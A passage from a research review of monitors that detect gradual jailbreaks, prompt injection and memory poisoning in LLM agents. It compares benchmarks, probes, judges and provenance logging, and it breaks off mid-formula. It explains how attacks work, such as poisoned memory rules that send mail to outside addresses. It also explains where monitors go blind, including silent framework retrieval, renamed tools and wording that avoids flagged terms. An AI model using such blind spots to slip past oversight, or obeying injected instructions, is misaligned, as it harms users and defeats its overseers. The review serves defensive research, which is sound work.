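CRA-Net's AUROC of 0.919 is weak evidence that its training on synthetic sessions transfers, because the attacks and the harmless chats in this test come from different collections. The hand-weighted score in the first row of the table, a crude measure of subject-hopping, has an AUROC of 0.063, which means it ranks the harmless chat above the attack in almost every pair. Reversing it would give 0.937, better than either learned version, so a detector could do well on this test by telling the two collections apart without recognising attacks. The threshold set on synthetic data did not transfer either. CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the human-written attacks at that threshold, with a false positive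 rate of 1.8%.

Mishra and colleagues recommend using ordinary chats to set the threshold instead. At a threshold of 0.492, the variant flagged none of 1,000 ShareGPT sessions and all of the synthetic test attacks. At 0.476, it flagged every ShareGPT session but only 90% of the attacks. Raising a threshold cannot raise recall, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even if the higher threshold works as described, it is only 0.016 above one that flags every ordinary session, which is too small a margin for real use.

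Qwen3Guard, a small general-purpose model that was not trained on this benchmark and does not use the three signals, beat CRA-Net on the test meant to show the value of CRA-Net's special-purpose design. The remaining arguments for CRA-Net are that it gives a score at every turn, shows which signal rose, and runs quickly. The speed argument is shaky because, although the network takes 0.2 milliseconds per eight-turn session, computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn at that length and 1.7 seconds per turn at 128 turns. Llama Guard processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. The paper puts Qwen3Guard at about 1.2 seconds per session, although its table of timings leaves that row empty.

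Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 needs some caution too, because the same results give it a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which would cap its AUROC at 0.95. The score also benefits from whatever separates the two collections. A new session-level detector should beat an off-the-shelf guard model on the same data before anyone maintains it, though guard models are easy to beat on harder data.

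### Finding the turn at which to step in

A monitor that blocks too late has failed, and one that blocks at the first mention of chemistry is useless to chemists. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, turn this into a precise target. Let xₜ be everything said before turn t, plus the user's current question and the reply the model has drafted but not yet sent. Let Suff(xₜ, g) equal 1 if that material would be enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal g. The turn to block is

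t* = min { t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }

or infinity if the dialogue never gets there. The definition depends on the model's reply as well as the question. The same questions may be harmless if the model answers in generalities, and dangerous if it supplies the missing detail.

To get examples with a known t*, the researchers ran an automated attacker against commercial models on 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. After each turn, a language model judged whether the attacker had obtained enough information, and a second model checked that judgment. The researchers paired these dialogues with harmless ones that use the same technical vocabulary, giving 8,000 of each. They then trained TurnGate, a monitor built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, first on the correct decision for each turn and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage used separate penalties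 for blocking early, missing the turn and interrupting a harmless user.

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless dialogues passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, full dialogue | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
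| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Labels for each turn clearly help, because the same base model interrupted 39% of harmless users when it was trained only on whether a dialogue was harmful overall, although it missed fewer attacks. The guard models flagged few of the attacks. One Qwen3Guard model scored 0.997 on CoSafe, but a larger version missed almost four in five attacks here, most likely because this attacker avoids the openly harmful wording that guard models learn to recognise.

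The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less fair than it looks. The full-dialogue judge was prompted to decide whether the current exchange produces harmful content, while the judge that saw only user messages was prompted to decide where the tasks lead when taken together. The second judge missed far fewer attacks, even though it had less to read. The 78.7% may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model's ability. The table doesn't include a full-dialogue judge prompted to assess the cumulative effect, which would have been the natural comparison.

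TurnGate still blocks one in six harmless test dialogues. These were chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. But if the rate were the same and one session in a thousand were an attack, only about 0.5% of blocked sessions would be attacks. TurnGate also performs worse outside the subject it was trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When the automated attacker could try other routes after being blocked, it succeeded on 26% of goals in the first round of attempts and nearly 68% by the fifth.

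The target is less fixed than the formula suggests because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, what counts as enough information depends on what the attacker already knows and on which model judges it. They call TurnGate's delay negligible without giving timings. TurnGate also has to read the finished draft, so an application can't show the reply word by word as the model writes it.

### Scoring what an agent does

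For an agent with tools, the record of actions may reveal more than the conversation. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the method banks use to detect card fraud, which relies on the sequence of purchases because no single purchase proves fraud. The detector runs after the model proposes an action and before the application carries it out. Depending on the detector's risk score, the application allows the action, restricts it (for example, by asking for confirmation) or blocks it.

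The score comes from 42 features in five groups. Eleven describe the current prompt, such as its length and suspicious keywords. Eight summarise the session, including retries, denied actions and drift. Six identify the proposed tool and whether it suits the request, and six record contact with untrusted content or sensitive resources. The last eleven are modelled on fraud signals: accumulated tool risk, bursts of high-risk actions, a first-time email recipient, and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside. XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these features into a probability.

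The team generated 12,000 sessions from templates, and half of the test sessions were attacks. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.97, with 90% precision and 66% recall, and stopped 92% of attacks before the unsafe action. Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because it is measured on every partial session separately, including openings in which nothing suspicious has happened yet. A classifier reading the text of the last three turns had 55% recall and stopped 77% of attacks.

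The fraud signals alone did nearly as well as all 42 features, and one of them measures the gap between a sensitive read and an outside transfer. A session counts as an attack if such a read and transfer occur together, or if a privileged action runs without authorisation. The detector was therefore partly learning the rule that had produced the labels, which explains much of its success and limits what that success proves. Real attacks that fit neither description would count as harmless in this data.

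Its speed is more convincing, at 4.6 milliseconds on one processor thread. Yu and colleagues describe this as more than nine times faster than "LLM-based detectors", which took about 43 milliseconds on a graphics card. Those detectors were simple classifiers that used Qwen3-4B embeddings as input. The comparison did not include prompting a language model for a verdict, which takes much longer.

### Giving a judge the whole transcript

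An LLM judge needs no feature design or training set, and it is close to perfect on easy material. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both the original and the paraphrased benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. It cost about $0.0003 per session and took one to three seconds, which they consider too slow and expensive to deploy at even moderate scale. Their objection to the cost seems too strict, since a million sessions would cost $300 and a company that runs agents already pays far more for the agents themselves. The delay and sending private conversations to an outside provider are more serious objections.

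LLM judges are less accurate on harder material. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmarks of complete agent runs on which even frontier models reached an F1 of only 76.7%. In *CAITLYN* (2026), an LLM judge raised no false alarms on several sets of injection attacks, but its recall ranged from 50% to 100%, and each verdict took four to five seconds. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered recall on every set where it had been below 100%. Several of these judges, especially GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

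Better judges also tend to be slower. On single prompts, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) measured an F1 of 0.844 at 1.5 seconds for a small Gemini model and 0.871 at about four seconds for GPT-5.1. Judges also use more tokens when they are given more to read. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies unfaithful behaviour by agents, found that a GPT-4o-mini judge used 1,160 tokens per run when it was given only the final answer and 4,960 when it was given everything.

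Those figures are for a single verdict at the end of the conversation. To stop an attack in progress, a judge must reread the transcript after every turn. With twenty turns of 500 tokens each, one final reading covers 10,000 tokens, while twenty readings of the growing transcript cover 105,000. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the total. The full transcript also exposes the judge to more of the attacker's text. *ScopeJudge* (2026) therefore compares five ways of choosing what a judge sees, weighing token use against exposure to injected text.

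On present evidence, a judge or a good guard model is the better first choice when a delay of a few seconds is acceptable, such as before an agent sends money or deletes files. Light models suit checks that must run on every step within milliseconds, but their accuracy figures come mostly from synthetic sessions that resemble their training data and probably won't hold elsewhere.

### From harmful requests to injected instructions

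Most of these results concern users who want something harmful. When the attack comes from an injected document, the model may never refuse anything, so a monitor can't rely on a falling refusal rate to detect it. Topic drift is no more reliable, because legitimate research tasks also change topic, and an agent tricked into forwarding a contract can stay on the subject of contracts throughout.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests both threats in one format, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Half of the comparison covers harmful goals that a user has split into innocent-looking requests, and the other half covers instructions hidden in tool results. Monitors that judged the agent's current action did well on both, with an AUROC of 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation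 fell to 0.52 on injections, close to guessing.

That collapse occurs because the harmless runs in the injection half also contain injected instructions, which the agent ignores. A monitor that correctly detects the malicious text will flag both groups and score no better than chance. The 0.52 therefore shows that content doesn't reveal whether the agent obeyed, not that such monitors miss injections. An operator who wants to know about every attempt would label the data differently.

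The guard models in the benchmark also work from fixed lists of harms, which have no category for an agent following the wrong instructions. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) found the same weakness when guard models were used to protect agents that browse the web, where an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 2.7 out of 100. Qwen3Guard's near-perfect result on human-written jailbreaks is therefore no reason to expect it to catch a poisoned web page. The fraud layer should be better at this because six of its features record contact with untrusted content. However, removing those features did not hurt its results, so detecting the synthetic attacks it was tested on evidently did not depend on them.

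Even the monitors that judged actions had trouble with timing. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Every monitor, including those with a high AUROC, did poorly on split requests by that measure.

Their injections are also simpler than the ones at issue here. All of them use one attack format from an older benchmark, and each arrives whole in a single tool result, after a run that was harmless until then. Research on gradual attacks offers little evidence on the harder cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that only a small and mixed group of the studies it covers involve tools or media other than text. These detectors are still largely untested against an injection spread over several documents while an honest user asks the questions.

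## Reading signals inside the model

Some detectors use the numbers a model computes as it processes a conversation, whereas filters, guard models and judges all use the conversation's text.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state, and the next layer computes new lists from these. The activation at the last token reflects the whole context up to that point. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

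z = w · h + b, p = σ(z)

Here h is the activation, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns z into a probability. The model already computes h, so a probe adds very little computation. SafeDream's per-turn risk score also came from activations.

### Activations before and after a document

An early method, TaskTracker, looks for task drift, a change in what the model is trying to do after it reads outside content. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, in *Get my drift?* (2024), record the activations once when the model has read only the user's task, and again when it has also read the document. They then take the difference:

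Δ = h(task + document) − h(task)

A clean document and one with an injected task should shift the model's activations differently, and a classifier learns to tell the two shifts apart. The researchers first used a prompt that drew the model's attention to the instructions in its context, but found that the classifier could work well without it.

Subtracting one reading from the other removes some of what they share, such as the subject of the user's request. It also requires a reading from before any untrusted text arrived, and that point is harder to define in an agent run where user messages and tool results alternate. The probes tested in 2026 mostly use a single activation instead of a difference, so their results are only indirect evidence about TaskTracker.

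### Probes on tool results

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran eight open-weight models through AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Before each of the agent's replies, a linear probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt, and tested them on sixteen combinations in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick each model's best layer.

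The probes detect that the model has read an injection, whether or not it obeys. Models often obeyed even when the signal was present. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, attack success on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to zero in difficult settings.

A classifier can reach much of that AUROC without looking inside the model. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, applied the same training recipe to six open models and compared the resulting probes with a classifier that used only seven counts, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. That classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and usually make tool results longer, so a classifier can learn when attacks tend to occur.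 A shortcut that works in both the training and test sets leaves no gap between their results, so the narrowing gap that Dong and colleagues had treated as a sign that their probes relied less on shortcuts does not rule shortcuts out.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment in the same task. A "clean twin" has the injection removed, and a "look-alike" has a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They then trained a new classifier with and without twins and look-alikes among its examples. These are the median shares flagged at the default threshold, in applications the probes had seen in training:

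| Case | Original recipe | New classifier, same data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The original probe scored attacks higher than their matched clean versions 87% of the time, so it had learned something about injections. But at its default threshold, it flagged most conversations without an injection. If 1% of tool results carried an attack, the original probe would send 315,000 of every million results for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the probe trained on matched data.

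Matched training is less clearly an improvement in applications outside the probe's training data. There, the matched probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it caught 58% of unformatted attacks, while the original probe caught 95%. Kale and Vishwanath also set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal tool results. At those thresholds, the original probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 74%.

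They also trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the matched data. It separated AgentDojo's attacks from clean twins at least as well as the matched probe did, without access to the model. The probe was better at catching unformatted attacks, and its threshold carried over better to new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks compared with 38% for the text classifier. This advantage is useful but much narrower than an AUROC near 0.98 suggests.

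### Documents that plant memories

Researchers can also use probes to look for documents meant to plant a false memory. In their study of memory poisoning, Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models, using 125 documents, each paired with an attacker's goal. They compared the clean documents with versions that had an injection at the end or at a random position. For each document, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the user's query.

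The best single-layer probes, which first compressed each activation to 64 numbers, had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 within a model. Moving the injection from the end to a random position changed the result by less than 0.005. Separation was usually strongest in the middle-to-late layers, and combining several layers often gave an AUROC above 0.95.

A probe trained on one model does not work directly on another, because each model arranges its activations differently. Pulipaka and colleagues first reduced both models' activations to their main directions of variation and applied the probe there. The AUROC was 0.48 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. They then looked for the rotation R that best fits the source model's activations Xₛ to the target model's activations Xₜ:

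R* = argmin ‖XₛR − Xₜ‖, subject to RᵀR = I

With this alignment, the AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models. Probes trained directly on the target model scored 0.77 to 0.88 in the same test, which used simpler probes than the within-model experiment. The models seem to share part of the signal. But transferring a probe saves a defender little work, because computing the rotation requires activations from both models on corresponding documents. A defender who has those documents, their labels and access to the target model can train a probe on it directly.

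The within-model figures also come from an easy comparison. The clean documents had no harmless text in the style of the attack, so a probe could have learned the attack's form, as the AgentDojo probes did. A probe's score does not indicate whether an attack worked. The best single-layer probe on gpt-oss-20b scored 0.98, although the model stored none of the attackers' memories in 250 attempts. The experiment covers only the session in which the assistant reads the document. In a later session, only the stored entry remains, so a probe would be applied to different text.

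### Gradients in a conversation

A gradient shows how small changes to a model's weights would affect its error on a particular output. GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, appends a compliant reply such as "Sure" to the user's prompt and computes the gradient for that reply. In a safety-trained model, unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients on a small set of weights. GradSafe averages the gradients of known unsafe prompts into a reference direction g, then scores a new prompt x by how closely its gradient matches:

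S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g)

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) extends this score to dialogue. At every turn, the detector joins the latest W user messages and scores the result. With W = 3, it scores messages 1–3, then 2–4, then 3–5. The conversation's score is the highest of these. The detector never uses the model's replies, so it can act before the model answers.

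On Llama 3.1 8B, three-message windows separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from 183 synthetic harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the false positive rate at the threshold chosen on synthetic data rose from 8.7% to 90.9%. Some of the gap comes from length, because the synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, while the researchers matched the WildChat sample to the length of the attacks. They also left some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample, so a few of the false alarms were arguably correct.

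The results also depended on the attack and the model. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. The table shows AUROC against the WildChat conversations:

| Attack and model | One message | Three messages | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
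| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Extra context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. That doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where using all the messages worked best, although detection was poor in every setting.

The Crescendo scores below 0.5 mean the detector usually ranked ordinary chats as more dangerous than successful attacks. Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, and the harmful material typically appears in the reply, which isn't part of the detector's input. Reversing the score would make the detector miss the human-written attacks instead. Even against those, the best setting caught 51% at a 10% false positive rate. These results give little support for using the method on gradual attacks, which are the attacks a dialogue detector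 needs to catch.

### Following activations across turns

Other monitors record how activations change during a session. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, takes the activation vₜ at each user turn and adds up the distances between successive turns:

Cₜ = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

The detector is based on the idea that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then escalates moves the model's activations along a longer path than an ordinary user does. An XGBoost classifier uses the length of this path, four related measures and the current activation. On 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five measures raised recall from 76.2% to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

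Detectors trained only on synthetic data had a 99.1% false positive rate on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. After Kulkarni added real chats and a third dataset to the training data, the best detector had 89.4% recall and a 2.4% false positive rate on a mixed test set, but its recall on the real chats was only 47% to 71%. The labels for the real chats came from an automated moderation flag on individual messages, so they don't establish that the attacks were gradual.

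Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs because it revealed conversation length. However, Kulkarni kept the cumulative distance, which can also reveal length, as it did in Ozmen and Majumdar's data.

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents by having a separate open model read the record of the run. It matches that model's activations at each step to a set of recurring patterns, and a small recurrent network then estimates the chance that the run will end unsafely. Training needs only one label per run. On ATBench, a benchmark of agent runs, TRACES scored up to 82.2 out of 100 for separating safe from unsafe runs before they finished, compared with 62.9 for the best competitor.

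That score overstates how useful the warnings would be. The two versions of TRACES warned before the end in only 41% and 48% of unsafe ATBench runs. For the version with the higher overall accuracy, about a quarter of early alerts were wrong. The patterns most associated with unsafe runs included continuing after irrelevant search results and retrying after unhelpful tool output. Both are signs of poor agent behavior and can occur without an attacker.

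There is less evidence on multi-turn data theft. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines activation probes for credential theft with a running estimate of how much secret information has leaked. The estimate caught attacks that per-turn detectors missed, but only in Chauhan and Revankar's own small synthetic test, and they call the results preliminary.

### Access, retraining and unfamiliar attacks

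A company that hosts an open-weight model can read its activations, while a customer of a closed model usually cannot. Gradient methods also need access to the weights. The customer can instead run a small open model over the transcript and probe that model, as TRACES does. Dong and colleagues found that a Qwen3-8B probe applied to other models' transcripts performed about as well as those models' own probes. This approach makes closed agents easier to monitor, but the probe shows how the small model processed the text and may miss cases where the agent processed it differently.

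Each new model also requires fresh activations, labelled examples and a new threshold. When Kulkarni applied probes using only the five path measures to other models, the average F1 was about 50%. Long sessions also require more memory. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that activations from long contexts were too large to load into processor memory at once, so they had to divide training into batches and spread evaluation across many machines.

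Recognising attacks that were not in the training data is harder. A probe can learn to separate attacks from harmless examples by any difference between them, such as their topic, format or source dataset. Kulkarni tested this by removing one source at a time from the training data. The detector caught none of the SafeDialBench attacks when trained without examples from that dataset, and it flagged every harmless LMSYS chat in the test when trained without harmless LMSYS chats.

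Dong and colleagues have the best evidence that probes can transfer. Their Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965 on two benchmarks it had not trained on. On attacks that another model had rewritten until they fooled the agent, probes for two models scored 0.999 and 0.992. However, the rewriting optimised the attacks against the agent, not the probes. The probes also only had to recognise an injection in the latest tool result, so it is unclear whether they would detect one spread across several results that each look harmless.

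## Tracing data from its source to the agent's actions

Some monitors track what an agent read, what it retrieved from memory and what it then did. They don't need the model's activations, as a probe does, or text that gives the attack away, as a filter or judge does, so rewording an attack does not help the attacker. They work from a log of the agent's steps, which can be kept for closed models too. *AgentSentry* (2026) notes that an application can often observe prompts, tool calls, tool results and pending actions even when the model runs remotely as a black box.

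Such a log still misses some effects. *AGATE* (2026) describes the agent harness, the software that assembles the context and carries out tool calls, as the natural place for a monitor because every action that starts with the model passes through it. However, the harness may record only the proposed call, so it can miss further effects if the call starts a script or contacts a remote service.

### What a provenance graph contains

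A provenance graph shows how information moves through a system, using points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) uses four types of node. Write nodes store content, retrieval nodes fetch it, processing nodes work on it, and action nodes affect the outside world.

Suppose an agent reads a document that contains a false rule about who should receive reports, and saves the rule to memory. A week later, the user asks the agent to send a report. The agent looks up the rule, drafts an email and sends it to the wrong person. As a graph, this is

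save rule (write) → recall rule (retrieval) → draft email (processing) → send email (action)

Each arrow means one step used the output of the step before it. Each node has a time and a value, observable(v), which is 1 if the operation appears in the log as a tool call and 0 otherwise.

A monitor can count on seeing a retrieval only if every route from the stored rule to the action goes through a logged one:

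for every path π from the stored content to the action, some retrieval node r on π has observable(r) = 1

A single unlogged route breaks this guarantee. Even when the condition holds, a log of tool calls contains the nodes and their times but none of the arrows. If an agent recalls a fact and then sends an email, the log shows the order of the two events but not whether the email used that fact. Leong therefore distinguishes coverage, which means the log contains a retrieval, from identification, which means knowing that this retrieval returned the attacker's content and that the action depended on it.

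### A retrieval before every successful attack

In Leong's main attack, a document gets an agent to store a malicious rule in one session, and in a later session the agent follows the rule and sends material to an outside address. The detector receives only the names, order and times of the tool calls in that later session, not memory contents, message text or recipients. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm if the agent recalled a memory before sending an email.

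When the agent could obtain the rule only through a logged memory tool, it retrieved from memory before the outgoing action in all 289 eligible successful attacks. These attacks covered four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 32B), memory lookup by exact name and by similarity search, and exfiltration by email and by document sharing. The result is largely expected, because an agent that can learn an address only by looking it up has to do so before using it. Leong concedes that the claim is "close to analytic once stated" and treats the measurements as the contribution.

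The 289 attacks also came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and a model tends to behave the same way in repeated runs of the same scenario. Leong had registered in advance a target of showing that exceptions occur in at most 10% of successful attacks. When scenarios are counted instead of runs, the upper limits on the rate of exceptions range from just over 10% to 35% across the eight groups of attacks, so no group met the target.

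On an older set of 2,520 runs with nine open-weight models, the simple rule flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of the 601 failed ones. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used 19 features of the tool-call sequence and raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.990. That improvement means little, because the runs produced only 22 different combinations of feature values, and a lookup table that stored the usual label for each combination also scored 0.990. More importantly, every run was an attempted attack, so the test could not measure how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work.

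### When the framework inserts the memory

Many applications retrieve memories automatically, as in the earlier example of the vegetarian user. Because the model makes no tool call, the retrieval node has the value 0 and the pattern does not appear in the log.

Leong compared the two designs on GPT-4.1. With a memory tool in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 runs and the trained classifier flagged all 39. With a retriever that inserted matching entries before the model started, the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 runs and the classifier flagged none. The higher success rate may have other causes, because the two set-ups also used different software and gave the agent different tools. But the retrieval left no trace because the second design made no retrieval call to log.

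Leong places two published families of memory attacks, MINJA and Zombie Agents, in this silent category. In Leong's own version of MINJA, when the agent read memory through a tool, a tool call returned the poisoned record before the outgoing action in all 80 successful attacks. This happened in none of the 141 successful attacks where the framework delivered the record. Leong reports the contrast as directional because the 141 attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios, one fewer than the registered minimum. Silent delivery hides where an instruction came from, but it doesn't always prevent an alert, since the classifier still flagged silent attacks in this experiment because of other features, such as a draft followed by a send.

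The same experiment shows that an attack success rate measured on a single office task can be misleading. The framework retrieved the poisoned record in every silent run, usually as the top match, but the agent acted on it in all 60 runs about meeting follow-ups and in none of the 60 about compliance reports.

In earlier versions of the study, Leong attributed the missing trace to agents choosing not to consult memory when an instruction was already in their context. Leong withdrew this interpretation after a later experiment refuted it. With the rule in context, Gemini 2.5 Pro also fetched it from memory in all 108 runs where the store held a copy, and in none of the 108 where it didn't. The counts for GPT-4.1 were the same. All the prompts told the agents to check their memory, so the experiment doesn't establish what they would do unprompted.

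Memory writes are sometimes logged even when reads are not. Among 28 successful attacks with silent delivery and no recall before the send, a rule that looked for a memory being saved before the send flagged 24. It caught none of 53 attacks in a design where the agent made no logged saves either. A much bigger practical problem is that it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sends.

### Harmless sends leave the same trace

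An assistant that looks up a project deadline and emails it to the team also recalls a memory before sending. To measure how often this sets off the detector, Leong ran 4,160 attack-free sessions. Each of 13 models completed 40 sessions in each of eight conditions, which varied the number of stored facts and whether the instructions made recall mandatory or optional.

The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when recall was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. It flagged exactly those sessions in which the agent consulted memory before sending a message, so its false positive rate equaled the rate at which agents did something their operators want them to do.

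Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, habitually checked memory before sending the email and had false positive rates of 76% to 100%. Others, including GPT-4.1, sent it without checking and had no false positives. An operator can't rely on choosing a model that doesn't check, because the habit depends on the memory tool. When GPT-4.1 could search memory by similarity instead of looking up entries by exact name, it searched before writing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions.

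At 98% recall and the lowest of these false positive rates, precision is 3.85% if one session in a hundred is an attack, or about 25 false alarms for every attack detected. At the highest false positive rate, precision falls to 0.17% if one session in a thousand is an attack. The pattern also appears when an attack fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini produced it in all 20 of their attack runs without sending anything to the attacker. Leong concludes that a recall before a send is a precondition for this attack, not a sign of malice.

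Checking whether the recipient is outside the organisation also flags legitimate external emails. The check separated attacks from harmless sessions perfectly at first, but only because every harmless email in the test went to a colleague. Leong then gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 legitimate tasks that involved writing to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of these emails, and the check flagged them all, which was inevitable because every recipient was external. A check requiring both an external recipient and an earlier recall still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

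An earlier version of the study recommended this combination, with the recall pattern as a first filter, followed by a recipient check. Leong has withdrawn that recommendation and now recommends no configuration for deployment. The current version also drops a set of results on newer models because nothing in the released files could reproduce them. The exact false positive rates come from simple office tasks and probably won't hold elsewhere, but the reason for them applies to any agent that uses memory properly. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) similarly argues that metadata alone is a poor basis for detecting attacks on tool use in general, because attacks mostly change the content of tool interactions and leave the structural metadata unchanged.

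### Logging retrieval as an event of its own

To address silent delivery, Leong proposes logging the framework's own retrievals as separate events. Existing software can do this. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, defines retrieval and memory operations as event types separate from tool calls, and ready-made instrumentation covers common retrieval frameworks.

With such a log, an investigator can establish whether and when a memory entered the context before an action. The log would not distinguish attacks from ordinary work, however. If a framework fetches memories before every reply, a retrieval precedes every action, so an alarm based only on the order of events would go off constantly. To be useful, each retrieval event has to record which entry the framework fetched and what it contained.

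Leong's experiments show how much it matters to log the contents of memory operations. In 15 of the 108 Gemini runs where the store held no copy of the rule, the agent still looked up a stored value. Ten of these runs fetched only irrelevant facts, and four requested entries that did not exist. In the remaining one, the agent had just saved the rule itself and then recalled it. A log of only operation names would show a lookup in all 15. Similarly, Leong could not tell from the original logs whether the saves that preceded a send had stored the attacker's content. In a rerun that recorded the contents, all 37 flagged saves had done so. However, a detailed log holds a second copy of users' private memories, which the operator has to protect.

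The classifier also depends on operation names. When the memory tool had a different name from the one in the training data, the classifier caught none of 38 successful GPT-4.1 attacks. After Leong mapped the new name to the old one, it caught 33. A software update that renames a tool could therefore disable such a detector without producing an error.

Even with better logging, investigators must infer the arrows of the graph unless the system records them when it writes a memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that each entry include its source type, time, authoring agent, supporting evidence, update history and how the agent transformed the original. *MAP-Graph* (2026) keeps this ancestry when agents summarise, whereas ordinary compaction can lose it. For example, if a poisoned document leads to one memory, and an agent condenses that memory into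 another, the new entry still lists the document among its ancestors.

*MemLineage* (2026) uses the ancestry to stop actions. It signs every entry cryptographically, records which entries the model derived from which, and refuses a sensitive tool call if the context behind it includes an entry with a strong enough link to an external source. Leong fairly objects that this requires changes to the memory system. Leong also objects that it cannot detect a malicious rule that the agent stored through its own authorised route, but this seems to overlook the derivation records, since a rule copied from an outside document should have that document as an ancestor. The links are probably a greater weakness, because an algorithm has to estimate how strongly one entry derives from another.

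### Asking whether the injection caused the action

In *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (ICML 2026), Mothukuri and Parizi try to establish the dependencies that a plain log leaves out. In their example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a code-management site. The page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent creates an access token and sends it to an outside address. Opening a settings page or creating a token can be legitimate, so the attack becomes apparent only from the connection between the hidden text and the final step.

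The CausalTrace system turns the record of a run into a structural causal model, a graph in which each arrow stands for a causal link. An arrow can show that data passed from one step to another, that trust did, or that one step made another possible. In a harmless run, data stays within trusted domains and the action can be traced back to the user's task. In an attack, a path leads from untrusted content to a sensitive action that the user never requested.

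CausalTrace then considers whether the harm would have occurred if something had blocked the injection. It uses the do-calculus, a set of rules by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for reasoning about interventions. In that notation, the quantity of interest is

P(harm | do(injection blocked))

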